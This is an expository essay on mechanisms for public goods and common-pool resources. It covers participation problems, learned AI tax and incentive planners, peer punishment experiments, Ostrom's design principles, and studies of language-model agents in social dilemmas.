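In the public goods game with five players, any tax rate above 0.7 is again enough to make people contribute. At a rate of 0.8, if everyone contributes 20, nobody pays tax and each ends up with 30. A lone free rider would end up with 44 without the tax, but with it he pays 0.8 × 20 = 16 and is left with 28.

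Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000), in *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods*, tested this mechanism in a large series of experiments. In the control treatment, without the mechanism, participants had a strong incentive to free ride. Introducing the mechanism immediately brought large gains in efficiency in many different settings. With it in place, the Nash equilibrium also predicted people's behaviour rather well.

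The experiments show that people respond to these incentives when somebody imposes them. But the experimenters set the payoffs and could make everyone pay the tax, so they did not have to find out how much people valued the good or persuade anyone to join.

### Free riding on the mechanism

Suppose players in the example above can stay outside the tax scheme. A player who stays out while the other four join contributes nothing, pays no tax and gets 44. If he joins, he gets 30. He therefore gains 14 by staying out, the same as he would gain by free riding without the scheme, so the players now face the dilemma when deciding whether to join.

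Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, argue that economists overlooked the problem of voluntary participation for decades. After Groves and Ledyard, many thought they had solved free riding in theory, but their mechanisms assumed that everyone takes part. A person who refuses to join a scheme for a public good usually still enjoys whatever the others provide.

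Saijo and Yamato study mechanisms that lead to a Lindahl equilibrium, an efficient outcome in which each person pays his own price per unit of the public good, equal to what one more unit is worth to him. In one of their examples, two people have wealth of 3 and 4. Each person's payoff is the money he keeps plus a constant times the natural logarithm of the amount of the public good, where the constant is 2 for the first person and 3 for the second.

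| | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 4.22 | 5.83 |
| Only the other joins | 5.20 | 6.08 |

If both join, they contribute 2 and 3. If the first person stays out, he keeps his 2 and still benefits from the second person's 3. Each would rather stay out if the other joins. But if neither joins, there is no public good, which both consider much worse, so the decision whether to join is a game of chicken.

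A weaker participation constraint would not reveal this problem, because both people prefer the scheme to having no public good. The scheme fails when they compare joining it with letting it run without them, which is the choice each of them faces.

The problem gets worse as groups grow, because one person's absence then makes less difference to the amount of the public good. Saijo and Yamato prove that with these logarithmic payoffs at least one person always prefers to stay out, whatever the group's size. They also examine payoffs in which people split their weight between private goods and the public good. The person who would contribute least then stays out if his weight on private goods is more than 50 per cent in a group of two, about 12 per cent in a group of four, 3 per cent in a group of ten and less than 0.2 per cent in a group of a hundred. They obtain similar results for voluntary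 contributions and for a much wider class of mechanisms, including many that are not efficient.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, apply the same reasoning to bargaining. According to the Coase theorem, people will negotiate an efficient outcome if they can make and enforce agreements at no cost. Dixit and Olson argue that if bargaining is voluntary, people first decide whether to take part.

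Suppose five people would each gain 4 from a path that costs 10. Those who come to a meeting split the cost equally, and they build the path if at least three come, because three people's gains cover the cost. If all five come, each pays 2, but anyone who expects the other four to come does better by staying at home and using the path for free. If exactly three come, none of them wants to leave, because the other two would not build the path. However, each of the three gains only 0.67 after paying, while the two who stay at home gain 4, so everyone would rather be one of the two. If they decide independently, and all with the same probability, each comes about 27 per cent of the time in equilibrium. They then build the path only 13 per cent of the time, although it is worth twice what it costs.

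The outcomes in Dixit and Olson's model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one. When Hong and Lim (2016) tested the game in a laboratory, the outcomes were more efficient than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups, but still not fully efficient.

Excluding people who don't pay, the seemingly obvious remedy, isn't always possible. A flood wall, for example, protects everyone behind it. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows that even when exclusion is possible, some people may wait until others have paid for the good and then negotiate access to it. By then the builders have already spent their money, so they gain from letting latecomers in for any fee.

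If people may refuse to join, an efficient mechanism can do worse than a scheme of voluntary contributions, in which each participant decides how much to give. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* finds that people are more likely to join the voluntary contribution scheme, so it may provide more of the public good on average.

Dixit and Olson describe a kind of coercion that restores efficiency. An enforcer who can compel people to join removes the temptation to stay out, but he also compels people like C, who must pay 30 for a wall that is worth 5 to him. If the enforcer exempts anyone who would lose by joining, A and B have a reason to claim that they would lose too. The enforcer cannot tell from a refusal whether someone dislikes the wall or hopes that his neighbours will pay for it.

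## Planners that learn which incentives to set

A designer who doesn't know how people will respond to a payment can try it, watch what they do and then adjust it. Researchers have automated this with planners, programs that learn which rewards and penalties lead a group to a good outcome. This is difficult because the players are learning at the same time. A new payment improves their welfare only if it changes what they learn to do next.

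### Looking one step ahead

Baumann and colleagues measured welfare as the sum of the players' own payoffs, *V*, which leaves out whatever the planner gives or takes. This gives an ordinary learning algorithm nothing to work with. Such an algorithm changes the planner's behaviour in whatever direction raises *V*, but the planner's payments do not appear in *V*, so no direction raises it. Baumann and colleagues therefore had the planner predict what the players would learn next:

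1. The players act, and the planner adds a reward or penalty to each player's payoff.
2. Each player *i* adjusts its policy parameters θ<sub>*i*</sub>, the numbers that determine how it plays, to raise its own payoff including the planner's payment: Δθ<sub>*i*</sub> = η<sub>*i*</sub>∇<sub>*i*</sub>(*V*<sub>*i*</sub> + *V*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>). Here *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's own payoff, *V*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*p*</sup> is the planner's payment, η<sub>*i*</sub> is the size of the player's learning steps, and ∇<sub>*i*</sub> is the rate of change as θ<sub>*i*</sub> changes.
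3. The planner estimates welfare after these adjustments as *V* + Σ Δθ<sub>*i*</sub> · ∇<sub>*i*</sub>*V*.
4. The planner changes its own parameters θ<sub>*p*</sub> in the direction that raises this estimate, which is Σ η<sub>*i*</sub>(∇<sub>*p*</sub>∇<sub>*i*</sub>*V*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>T</sup>∇<sub>*i*</sub>*V*.

Each term in the last expression multiplies how much a change in the incentives would alter a player's next step by how much that step would affect everyone's welfare.

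In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, if the players cooperate with probabilities *x* and *y*, the first player's expected payoff is 1 − *x* + 3*y* and their joint payoff is 2 + 2*x* + 2*y*. If the planner pays a bonus of *b* for cooperating, the first player's payoff becomes 1 + (*b* − 1)*x* + 3*y*. A player that adjusts its probability directly then changes *x* by η(*b* − 1) in its next step. If both players do this, their joint payoff changes by 4η(*b* − 1). The look-ahead therefore favours a higher bonus from the start, even while *b* is below 1 and the players are still drifting towards defection.

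With no limit on payments, the planner could give each player the sum of everyone else's payoffs, so that each would gain whatever the group gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would cost the planner 6 a round when both players cooperate. Baumann and colleagues limited each payment to 3 and subtracted α times the overall size of the expected payments from the planner's objective, for both fines and rewards.

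The look-ahead requires unusual access to the players, because the planner must know their policies and how they learn. If the policies are hidden, Baumann and colleagues suggest estimating them by choosing the parameters that make the observed actions most likely. If a player cooperates in 30 rounds out of 100, for example, the estimated probability of cooperation is 0.3. They left testing this method to later work.

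### Three games

In the experiments, two players learned for 4,000 episodes, starting with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating. All three games had R = 3 and P = 1. The table shows how often both players cooperated at the end, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fear | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
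| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner, then 4,000 episodes without it | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner whose payments sum to zero | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates payoffs from samples | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection. The cost term explains the switch. When a player cooperates a quarter of the time, a bonus of 2 for cooperating costs 0.5 a round on average, and a fine of 2 for defecting costs 1.5. When the player cooperates 99 per cent of the time, the bonus costs 1.98 and the fine only 0.02. By the end, the planner gave almost no rewards or fines.

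Greed and fear explain what happened when Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off. In the stag hunt, a player does better by cooperating if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. The players began below that level and would have learned to defect, but the planner raised them far above it. Because the stag hunt involves no greed, they then had no reason to return to defecting. Enforcement can therefore end once it has overcome fear, but it must continue where greed remains, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

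The result for Chicken is less clear-cut. Each player gains 0.5 by defecting on a reliable cooperator but does better by cooperating if the other cooperates less than two-thirds of the time. Without the planner, both defect more often until one player's cooperation rate falls below two-thirds, and the other then returns to cooperating. The 53.8 per cent figure was probably recorded while this change was still under way, because these players learn slowly when they are nearly certain to choose one action.

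The planner whose payments had to sum to zero could only move money from one player to the other. This is enough in principle, because transferring a little more than 1 from a defector to a lone cooperator makes cooperation dominant in all three games. In the stag hunt, however, the spread of results was what seven successful runs and three complete failures would produce. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention in that game is to reward mutual cooperation and punish mutual defection, which transfers cannot do. The game's payoffs may also have contributed, because a lone stag hunter adds nothing to the pair's joint payoff. Once both players have almost stopped cooperating, the look-ahead therefore shows almost no gain from encouraging either of them.

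Estimating payoffs from samples of play also led to large rewards and penalties, which averaged 4.89 a round in the stag hunt, more than the 4 the pair gained by cooperating. Even this planner had access to the players' policies. The exact method worked in a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, applied the approach to a game in which players move around collecting coins. Each run of that game took 250,000 episodes, over 60 times as many as in the matrix games.

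### Electing a sovereign

Those players had no say in whether they got a planner, but the players in Long's (2019) undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature*, could vote on one. Four players move around a grid of 16 squares, claiming the squares they occupy. On its turn, a player gets one point for each square it owns. A player who invades someone else's square gains 10 points, and the owner loses 25.

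The players use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and corrects it after every move. Left to themselves, they did hardly better than players who moved at random. Long made three changes:

- **Shared learning.** When one player learns from a move, the others update their tables as if they had made the move themselves.
- **A binding vote.** After each round, the players vote on whether to defer to a sovereign. If at least three of the four do, everyone stays at home and farms until the next vote.
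- **Rewards and penalties.** If the vote succeeds, every player receives a bonus, which Long gives as 10 points in one chapter and 15 in another. If it fails, those who voted to defer lose 10 points.

With these changes, the players learned to vote reliably for the sovereign, and invasions fell to zero. Without them, invasions continued and the players voted for the sovereign erratically.

Long's sovereign never punishes a defector. If the vote to elect it succeeds, the program removes the option to invade. If the vote fails, the program penalises the players who wanted to cooperate, which Long intended to represent the danger of disarming alone. The sovereign is also a fixed part of the game, so it can't be idle or corrupt as an agent could. And because the program binds the minority to the result of the vote, it already acts as an enforcer before the players elect a sovereign.

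The comparison was also uneven, because the ordinary players could vote and collect the sovereign's bonus too, but Long did not let them learn from it. He never tested the three changes separately, so his results cannot show how much the sovereign contributed.

Long also calculated which type of dilemma his game was, and found a stag hunt in about two-thirds of 15 trials. But the payoffs were very close together. In the trial he reports in full, mutual cooperation was worth 0.459 and mutual defection 0.455, so small random differences could have changed the classification.

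### Learning to tax

In these games, the planner's task is to bring about cooperation, and it is clear which actions count as cooperating. A government setting income tax has no equally clear goal. Higher rates let it share out more money but also discourage people from earning it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small economy in which agents collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket once a year and shares the revenue equally among the agents. It can see trades but not how skilled each agent is.

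Every change in the tax changes what the agents should learn, and their new behaviour changes which tax is best. To manage this feedback, Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents under highly random taxes, so that they learned to respond to many different rates before the planner began to optimise the tax.

They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from how strongly incomes respond to them. In a simple economy that satisfied the formula's assumptions, the two gave nearly the same result. In the trading economy with four agents, the planner did 8 per cent better than the formula on a welfare measure that gave more weight to poorer agents, and 12 per cent better on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, its lead shrank to 2 per cent on the first measure and 8.6 per cent on the second.

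In this economy, the best builder buys less wood and stone when its tax rate rises, so the poorer agents that sell them earn less, even though the higher rate doesn't apply to them. Saez's formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect other people.

The agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years, which was profitable because the planner had set higher rates on middle incomes than on the bracket above. For example, suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 and 10 per cent on anything more. An agent who earns 100 a year pays 100 in tax over two years, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 60. The agents did not do this under a schedule modelled on American federal tax, whose rates rise with income. The planner's schedule still beat the others, because the planner had learned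 its rates while the agents were avoiding tax in this way.

### Letting players choose the mechanism

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes, whereas Zheng and colleagues had chosen what theirs should maximise. The planner decided how to divide the common fund in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, played by groups of four people. One player in each group received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10.

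Testing every version of the planner on people would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to play and vote as people had in earlier games. They trained the planner to win the networks' votes, tested it on new groups of people, and used the data from those tests to improve the networks and then the planner.

In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the planner's scheme and ten under a rival scheme, then voted on which to play under again for money.

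| Rival scheme | What each player receives | Vote for the planner's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | An equal share of the fund | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times his own contribution | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | A share based on what fraction of his coins he gave | 54.5% |

The planner's scheme resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins, which works as a fine on free riders. The planner can impose this fine only because it can withhold the money from individual players, which it could not do with the protection of a flood wall.

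When the richest player had five times as many coins as each of the others, the planner's scheme had no clear lead over the liberal egalitarian one. Koster and colleagues also trained people for about an hour and paid them £2 a vote to divide the fund themselves. The planner's scheme won 63.3 per cent of the vote against them.

Koster and colleagues also trained a second planner on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. The richest player then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the planner trained on human behaviour.

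### Planners since 2025

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used a language model as the planner and up to 100 copies of it as workers. The model was a small one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each worker had a description based on American census data. One was an entrepreneur who regarded high taxes as a punishment for success. The planner received a written record of past tax rates and their results, and could change each of seven rates by up to 20 percentage points a year. Neither the planner nor the workers were trained further, so they could learn only from the text they were given.

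If the planner judges a tax before the workers have adjusted to it, the planner measures their response to the previous tax. With a tax year of 8 steps, the planner reached 62 per cent of the best attainable welfare, compared with 90 per cent when the year lasted 128 steps. The planner of Baumann and colleagues predicts how agents learn. Waiting for the workers to adjust makes that prediction unnecessary, but it keeps each bad tax in force for a whole year.

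The planner's final tax produced 93 per cent more welfare than current American rates. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract an improvement over Saez's method, but in their results a schedule tuned by that method produced 114 per cent more welfare than current rates. They found this schedule by searching around the planner's own, so there was a better tax close to the one the planner chose. In *TaxAgent* (2025), another tax planner built on a language model made incomes more equal without greatly reducing productivity.

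Other recent work addresses the hidden information that Baumann and colleagues left for later. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a planner that doesn't know the agents' costs, such as how inconvenient it is for a household to use electricity at another time of day. The planner has to use the same payments to guide the agents and to learn their costs, and the most informative payment may not guide them best. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends the problem to situations that change over time. The planner sets incentives for a whole season, then uses what it observes to set the next season's incentives.

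A planner can also learn from examples of what it should achieve. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) ranks past runs by how well the group withstood disruptions, then infers individual rewards that favour the better runs. With these rewards, shared systems lasted longer and collapsed less often. The method requires knowing when disruptions occur and observing everything in the environment.

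### Who chooses the goal?

The better a planner maximises the wrong objective, the more harm it does. In the Cournot market, the objective that Baumann and colleagues used ignores the buyers, so a planner maximising it would teach the two firms to collude. Even reasonable objectives can conflict. In the simulations by Zheng and colleagues, Saez's tax always beat the American-style schedule on welfare but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity.

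Koster and colleagues let people vote so that researchers would not have to choose the objective, but they acknowledge that a majority could use the method against a minority. This happened in one of the simulations by Karten and colleagues, where workers elected the planner. Two of three workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Koster and colleagues suggest building protection for minorities into the objective, though somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how much.

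*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes describing the goal in words and having a language model turn the description into a reward program. One example goal is for robots to work together "efficiently without collisions". Writing this description is easier than writing the program by hand, but it doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable to prevent one collision. The program needs a number for that trade-off, which the language model will set if the designer doesn't.

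### Players who exploit the planner's learning

The agents who shifted their income between years exploited a fixed tax schedule. Players could also exploit the way a planner learns. The planner that Baumann and colleagues trained pays bonuses while cooperation is rare and stops once it is common. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma realised this and cooperated only half the time, at random, and that the planner kept paying them the maximum bonus of 3. Each would average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating without a bonus. The players in the experiments could not do this, because each adjusted its behaviour to the current payments without considering how the planner would react.

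*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* likewise assumes that agents respond to each payment in whatever way suits them best at the time. A household that knew the planner was estimating its costs might do better by refusing a payment it would otherwise accept, so that the planner would offer more next time.

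## Punishment by the members themselves

Members of a group without a sovereign can still punish offenders themselves. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that everyone in the state of nature may punish whoever breaks the law of nature, even if the offence harmed somebody else. He thought the punishment should be severe enough to make the offence "an ill bargain to the offender" and to deter others. Hobbes set the same standard, but for punishment by the sovereign.

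Locke didn't expect this to work well. Nobody has written the law down, so people disagree about what it forbids and what deserves punishment. They also judge their own cases, and anger makes them punish too harshly. When the victim is somebody else, they care too little to act. Strong offenders will fight back, which makes punishing them dangerous. Locke concluded that people should set up a government to provide a known law, an impartial judge and the force to carry out sentences.

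### Talk and fines in a shared pool

Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this claim by letting some groups talk, some fine one another, and some do both. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes this line of experiments and its results.

Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens a round and divided them between a safe activity with a fixed return and a common pool. The pool paid less per token as the group put more in, just as each boat catches less when more boats fish. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but in equilibrium each person puts in 8, for a total of 64.

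If the pool contains *X* tokens, the group's gain over the safe return is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*). This product is 36 × 36 = 1,296 at the best level and 64 × 8 = 512 in equilibrium, so the equilibrium gain is less than 40 per cent of the maximum. The table shows the results for groups whose members had 25 tokens each. Participants had to pay a fee to fine somebody, and the last column subtracts both fees and fines.

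| Condition | Share of maximum gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One conversation | 55% | 55% |
| A conversation before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines alone | 37% | 9% |
| One conversation, then fines | 85% | 67% |
| One conversation, then fines that the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

Participants who could fine but not talk mostly fined the people who had put the most into the pool, and overuse fell. But they spent so much on fining one another that they ended up worse off than groups with no fines at all. Groups that could only talk did much better, although nobody enforced their promises. Groups that talked and then voted to have fines did best. Their members broke agreements only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in groups that talked once and had no fines. But these groups chose to have fines, so they may have been more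 cooperative to begin with.

Talking worked less well when people had more to gain by breaking their agreements. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each reached 99 per cent of the maximum if they could talk before every round. If everyone else keeps to the level that is best for the group, an average of 4.5 tokens each, someone with 10 tokens can nearly double his gain from the pool by putting them all in, while someone with 25 can multiply it by two and a half by putting in about 20.

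Talk did more than help people work out the best level. When an experimenter told participants what it was, they changed their behaviour for one round and then went back to overusing the pool. Ostrom thinks that talking also let people make an explicit agreement, see that most of them were keeping it, and scold the group when somebody didn't. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talk also worked better than penalties in a computer game where participants moved around a screen collecting tokens. Ostrom points out in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), that game theory does not predict this effect of talk, because a promise that nobody enforces leaves the payoffs unchanged.

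### Fines without talk

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter got much better results from fines alone in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Participants played the public goods game in groups of four, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of participants contributed nothing in the final round, and the rest contributed little. When participants could pay to reduce one another's earnings, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the endowment. Punishment worked best in groups that stayed together, where 82.5 per cent of participants contributed their whole endowment in the final round.

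*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, a later experiment, found that punishment by peers did not increase cooperation or the yield of the resource, whether or not people could talk. Talking increased both and made punishment unnecessary. The experiment used a nonlinear game, where the value of another unit depends on how much the group has already provided. In the experiments by Ostrom and colleagues, however, adding fines to a single conversation did improve results.

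Locke's complaint about the unwritten law may explain why fines alone do better in Fehr and Gächter's game than in the shared pool. Every unit contributed in their game helps the group equally, so the group does best when everyone contributes everything, and anyone who holds back is clearly a free rider. In the shared pool, the group does best by putting in 36 tokens out of a possible 200, which few people would guess. A person who puts in 8 may be cheating or may think he is taking his fair share, and if someone fines him he may not know what he did wrong. If the members first agree on how much each may put in, they know what counts as cheating before anyone is punished.

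### Why would anyone pay to punish?

Suppose a player can spend 1 unit to take 3 from another, as in many later experiments. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a free rider gains 12 by keeping his 20 units, and the others can cancel that gain by spending 4 between them. If he then contributes everything in the next round, each of them earns 8 more, so one member would profit even if she paid the whole 4 herself.

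She would gain 8 instead of 4 if another member paid for the punishment, so the members are playing a game of chicken over who punishes. Someone who contributes to the common fund but leaves punishment to others is a second-order free rider. The members can reduce this problem by paying in advance for an institution that punishes for them.

If the players care only about their own earnings and know when the game will end, nobody should punish. Punishing in the last round costs money and cannot bring any later benefit, so nobody does it. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier round, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The threat of punishment is therefore not credible, and the players should contribute no more than they would without it.

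Fehr and Gächter's participants punished anyway, even in groups that changed every round, where a punisher could hardly expect to benefit. This suggests that people dislike free riders enough to pay for revenge. Ostrom similarly infers that her participants got some personal reward from fining others. A free rider who expects anger has a reason to take the threat of punishment seriously, even though carrying it out would leave the punisher poorer.

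But people do consider the cost. Participants in the shared-pool experiments fined one another more when fining was cheaper. In another experiment by Fehr and Gächter, reported in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), 84 per cent of participants punished somebody at least once in six rounds, but only about a third did so more than five times, so some did much more of the punishing than others. Ostrom also describes a model of irrigation in which farmers can keep water theft in check only if whoever catches a thief receives enough to cover the cost of watching.

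### Antisocial punishment and revenge

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the public goods game with students in sixteen cities and published the results as *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, people often paid to punish members who had contributed at least as much as they had. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and common in Athens. When punishment was available, members contributed an average of about 18 units out of 20 in Boston and about 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse acts such as tax evasion and fare dodging.

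Antisocial punishment, in which members punish those who contribute, weakens deterrence in the same way as an enforcer's mistakes. If a free rider gains 12 and expects to lose 18 in fines, contributing stops being worthwhile once contributors expect to lose more than 6 to punishment. Better information would reduce an enforcer's mistakes, but it does not help when members punish cooperators on purpose.

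Some of these punishers may want revenge on contributors who they think punished them earlier. Participants in the shared-pool experiments never learned who had fined them, but Ostrom thinks they fined people they suspected. When Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let participants retaliate against those who had punished them, participants became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down.

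Even his participants could not refuse to pay a fine, because the experimenter deducts it from their earnings, whereas Locke's offender can resist with force. The experimenter also shows everyone accurate records of what the others contributed. Groups in these experiments therefore decide for themselves whom to punish, but a central authority supplies the evidence and collects the fines, which they would have to do themselves outside the laboratory.

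### Moving to the group that punishes

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had participants in a public goods game choose before each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Most preferred the group without sanctions at first. By the end, 92.9 per cent were in the group with sanctions, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The average contribution was 18.3 out of 20.

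In the schemes that Saijo and Yamato studied, people stay out because they can enjoy the public good without joining. Here, each group shared its fund only among its own members. Once the contributors had moved, free riders had nobody left to exploit and did better by following them, even though they then had to contribute or face punishment. The result therefore applies to goods that, unlike the farmers' flood wall, a group can keep from outsiders.

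Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested language models using the same design, with seven copies of one model playing 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and another 20 to spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The prompts explained the rules and the history of play but did not give the models a goal. Some of the models tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

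| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
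| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. The paper's title attributes this to reasoning, but the models also differ in other ways, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. Two of the three versions of o3-mini mostly gave the same middling amount every round, whereas o1-mini was a clear free rider, contributing 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which come from one run each.

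People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Without punishment, players who contributed *c* on average would earn 40 + 0.6*c* a round. At high effort, o3-mini would have earned 47.5, but it earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed only about one token more than o3-mini and lost almost nothing to punishment.

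The experiment provides little evidence about whether a cooperative model would punish a free rider, because the conventional models never played with one. Each played only with copies of itself, and none of those copies contributed 5 tokens or fewer in any round. A group that mixed Llama with o1-mini would test this better.

Newer models seem to need some restraint on free riding. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies with selfish or public-spirited aims for three social dilemmas. They then simulated users who adopted whichever kind of assistant earned more. In large groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare fell. The players could not punish one another, and they saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round, so they would not have known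 whom to punish.

### Rules the members write themselves

Ostrom also studied groups that make their own rules outside the laboratory. In *Governing the Commons*, she compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that had lasted for a long time with others that had failed. She could not find specific rules that worked everywhere, but the successful systems tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

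- **Boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- **Fit.** The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also pay more.
- **Participation.** Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
- **Monitoring.** Users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and one another.
- **Graduated sanctions.** The penalty for a first offence is very light, and it rises if the offender repeats it.
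- **Settling disputes.** Members have a quick, cheap and local way to resolve conflicts.
- **Recognition.** The government accepts their right to make their own rules.
- **Layers.** When the resource is part of a larger system, local groups belong to larger organisations.

Several of these address Locke's complaints. People who helped write a rule are more likely to know what it forbids, and a local meeting can settle whether somebody broke it. A light first penalty does less harm to someone who made an honest mistake and gives him less reason for revenge. In the cases Ostrom and her colleagues examined, nobody used the grim trigger, which ends all cooperation after one offence.

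Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás (2009) reviewed more than 100 studies of these principles and found that two-thirds supported them. This doesn't prove that adopting the principles makes a group succeed, since people who already trust one another may find them easier to adopt. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize website's summary of Ostrom's work, says that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders do them, and that users often take part for modest rewards.

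In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let language models make their own rules. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units a round to survive. After each round, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. The agents then discuss what to do, and each may propose a law written as a short program. A checker tests the law and previews its effects, and the agents vote. If a majority approves, the law applies automatically in that round and every later one. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member.

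Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each in every condition. In the comparison runs, the agents could talk but not make laws. A community counted as surviving if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled some members.

| Condition | Sustainable catch by the end | Needed for five agents | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
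|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points. In 12 of the 40 matched pairs of runs, only the community with laws survived, and in 3, only the community without them did. The difference is statistically significant as a single test (*p* = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons that Rehm made (*p* = 0.211).

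The gain vanished under fatal scarcity, where by the end the lake could feed only four agents. Expelling one early enough could have saved the others, but the agents almost never approved it. Across all three conditions, 16.9 per cent of proposals were laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled. Only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of limits on catches.

The agents' reluctance depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice. In a separate test, Rehm asked models to vote on two versions of the same law. The version whose preview named the victim won 8 per cent of the votes. Support rose to 55 per cent when the expulsion was delayed to a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Models also voted in their own interest. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3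 per cent when it named Qwen's own agent.

These communities govern themselves, but a program enforces the laws they pass, not their members. No member gives up anything to punish others, and nobody can resist or take revenge. The agents therefore avoid second-order free riding, but they still fail under fatal scarcity. Fines for overfishing cannot solve this because there isn't enough for everyone, as with Eggers's two people who need the same thing to survive.

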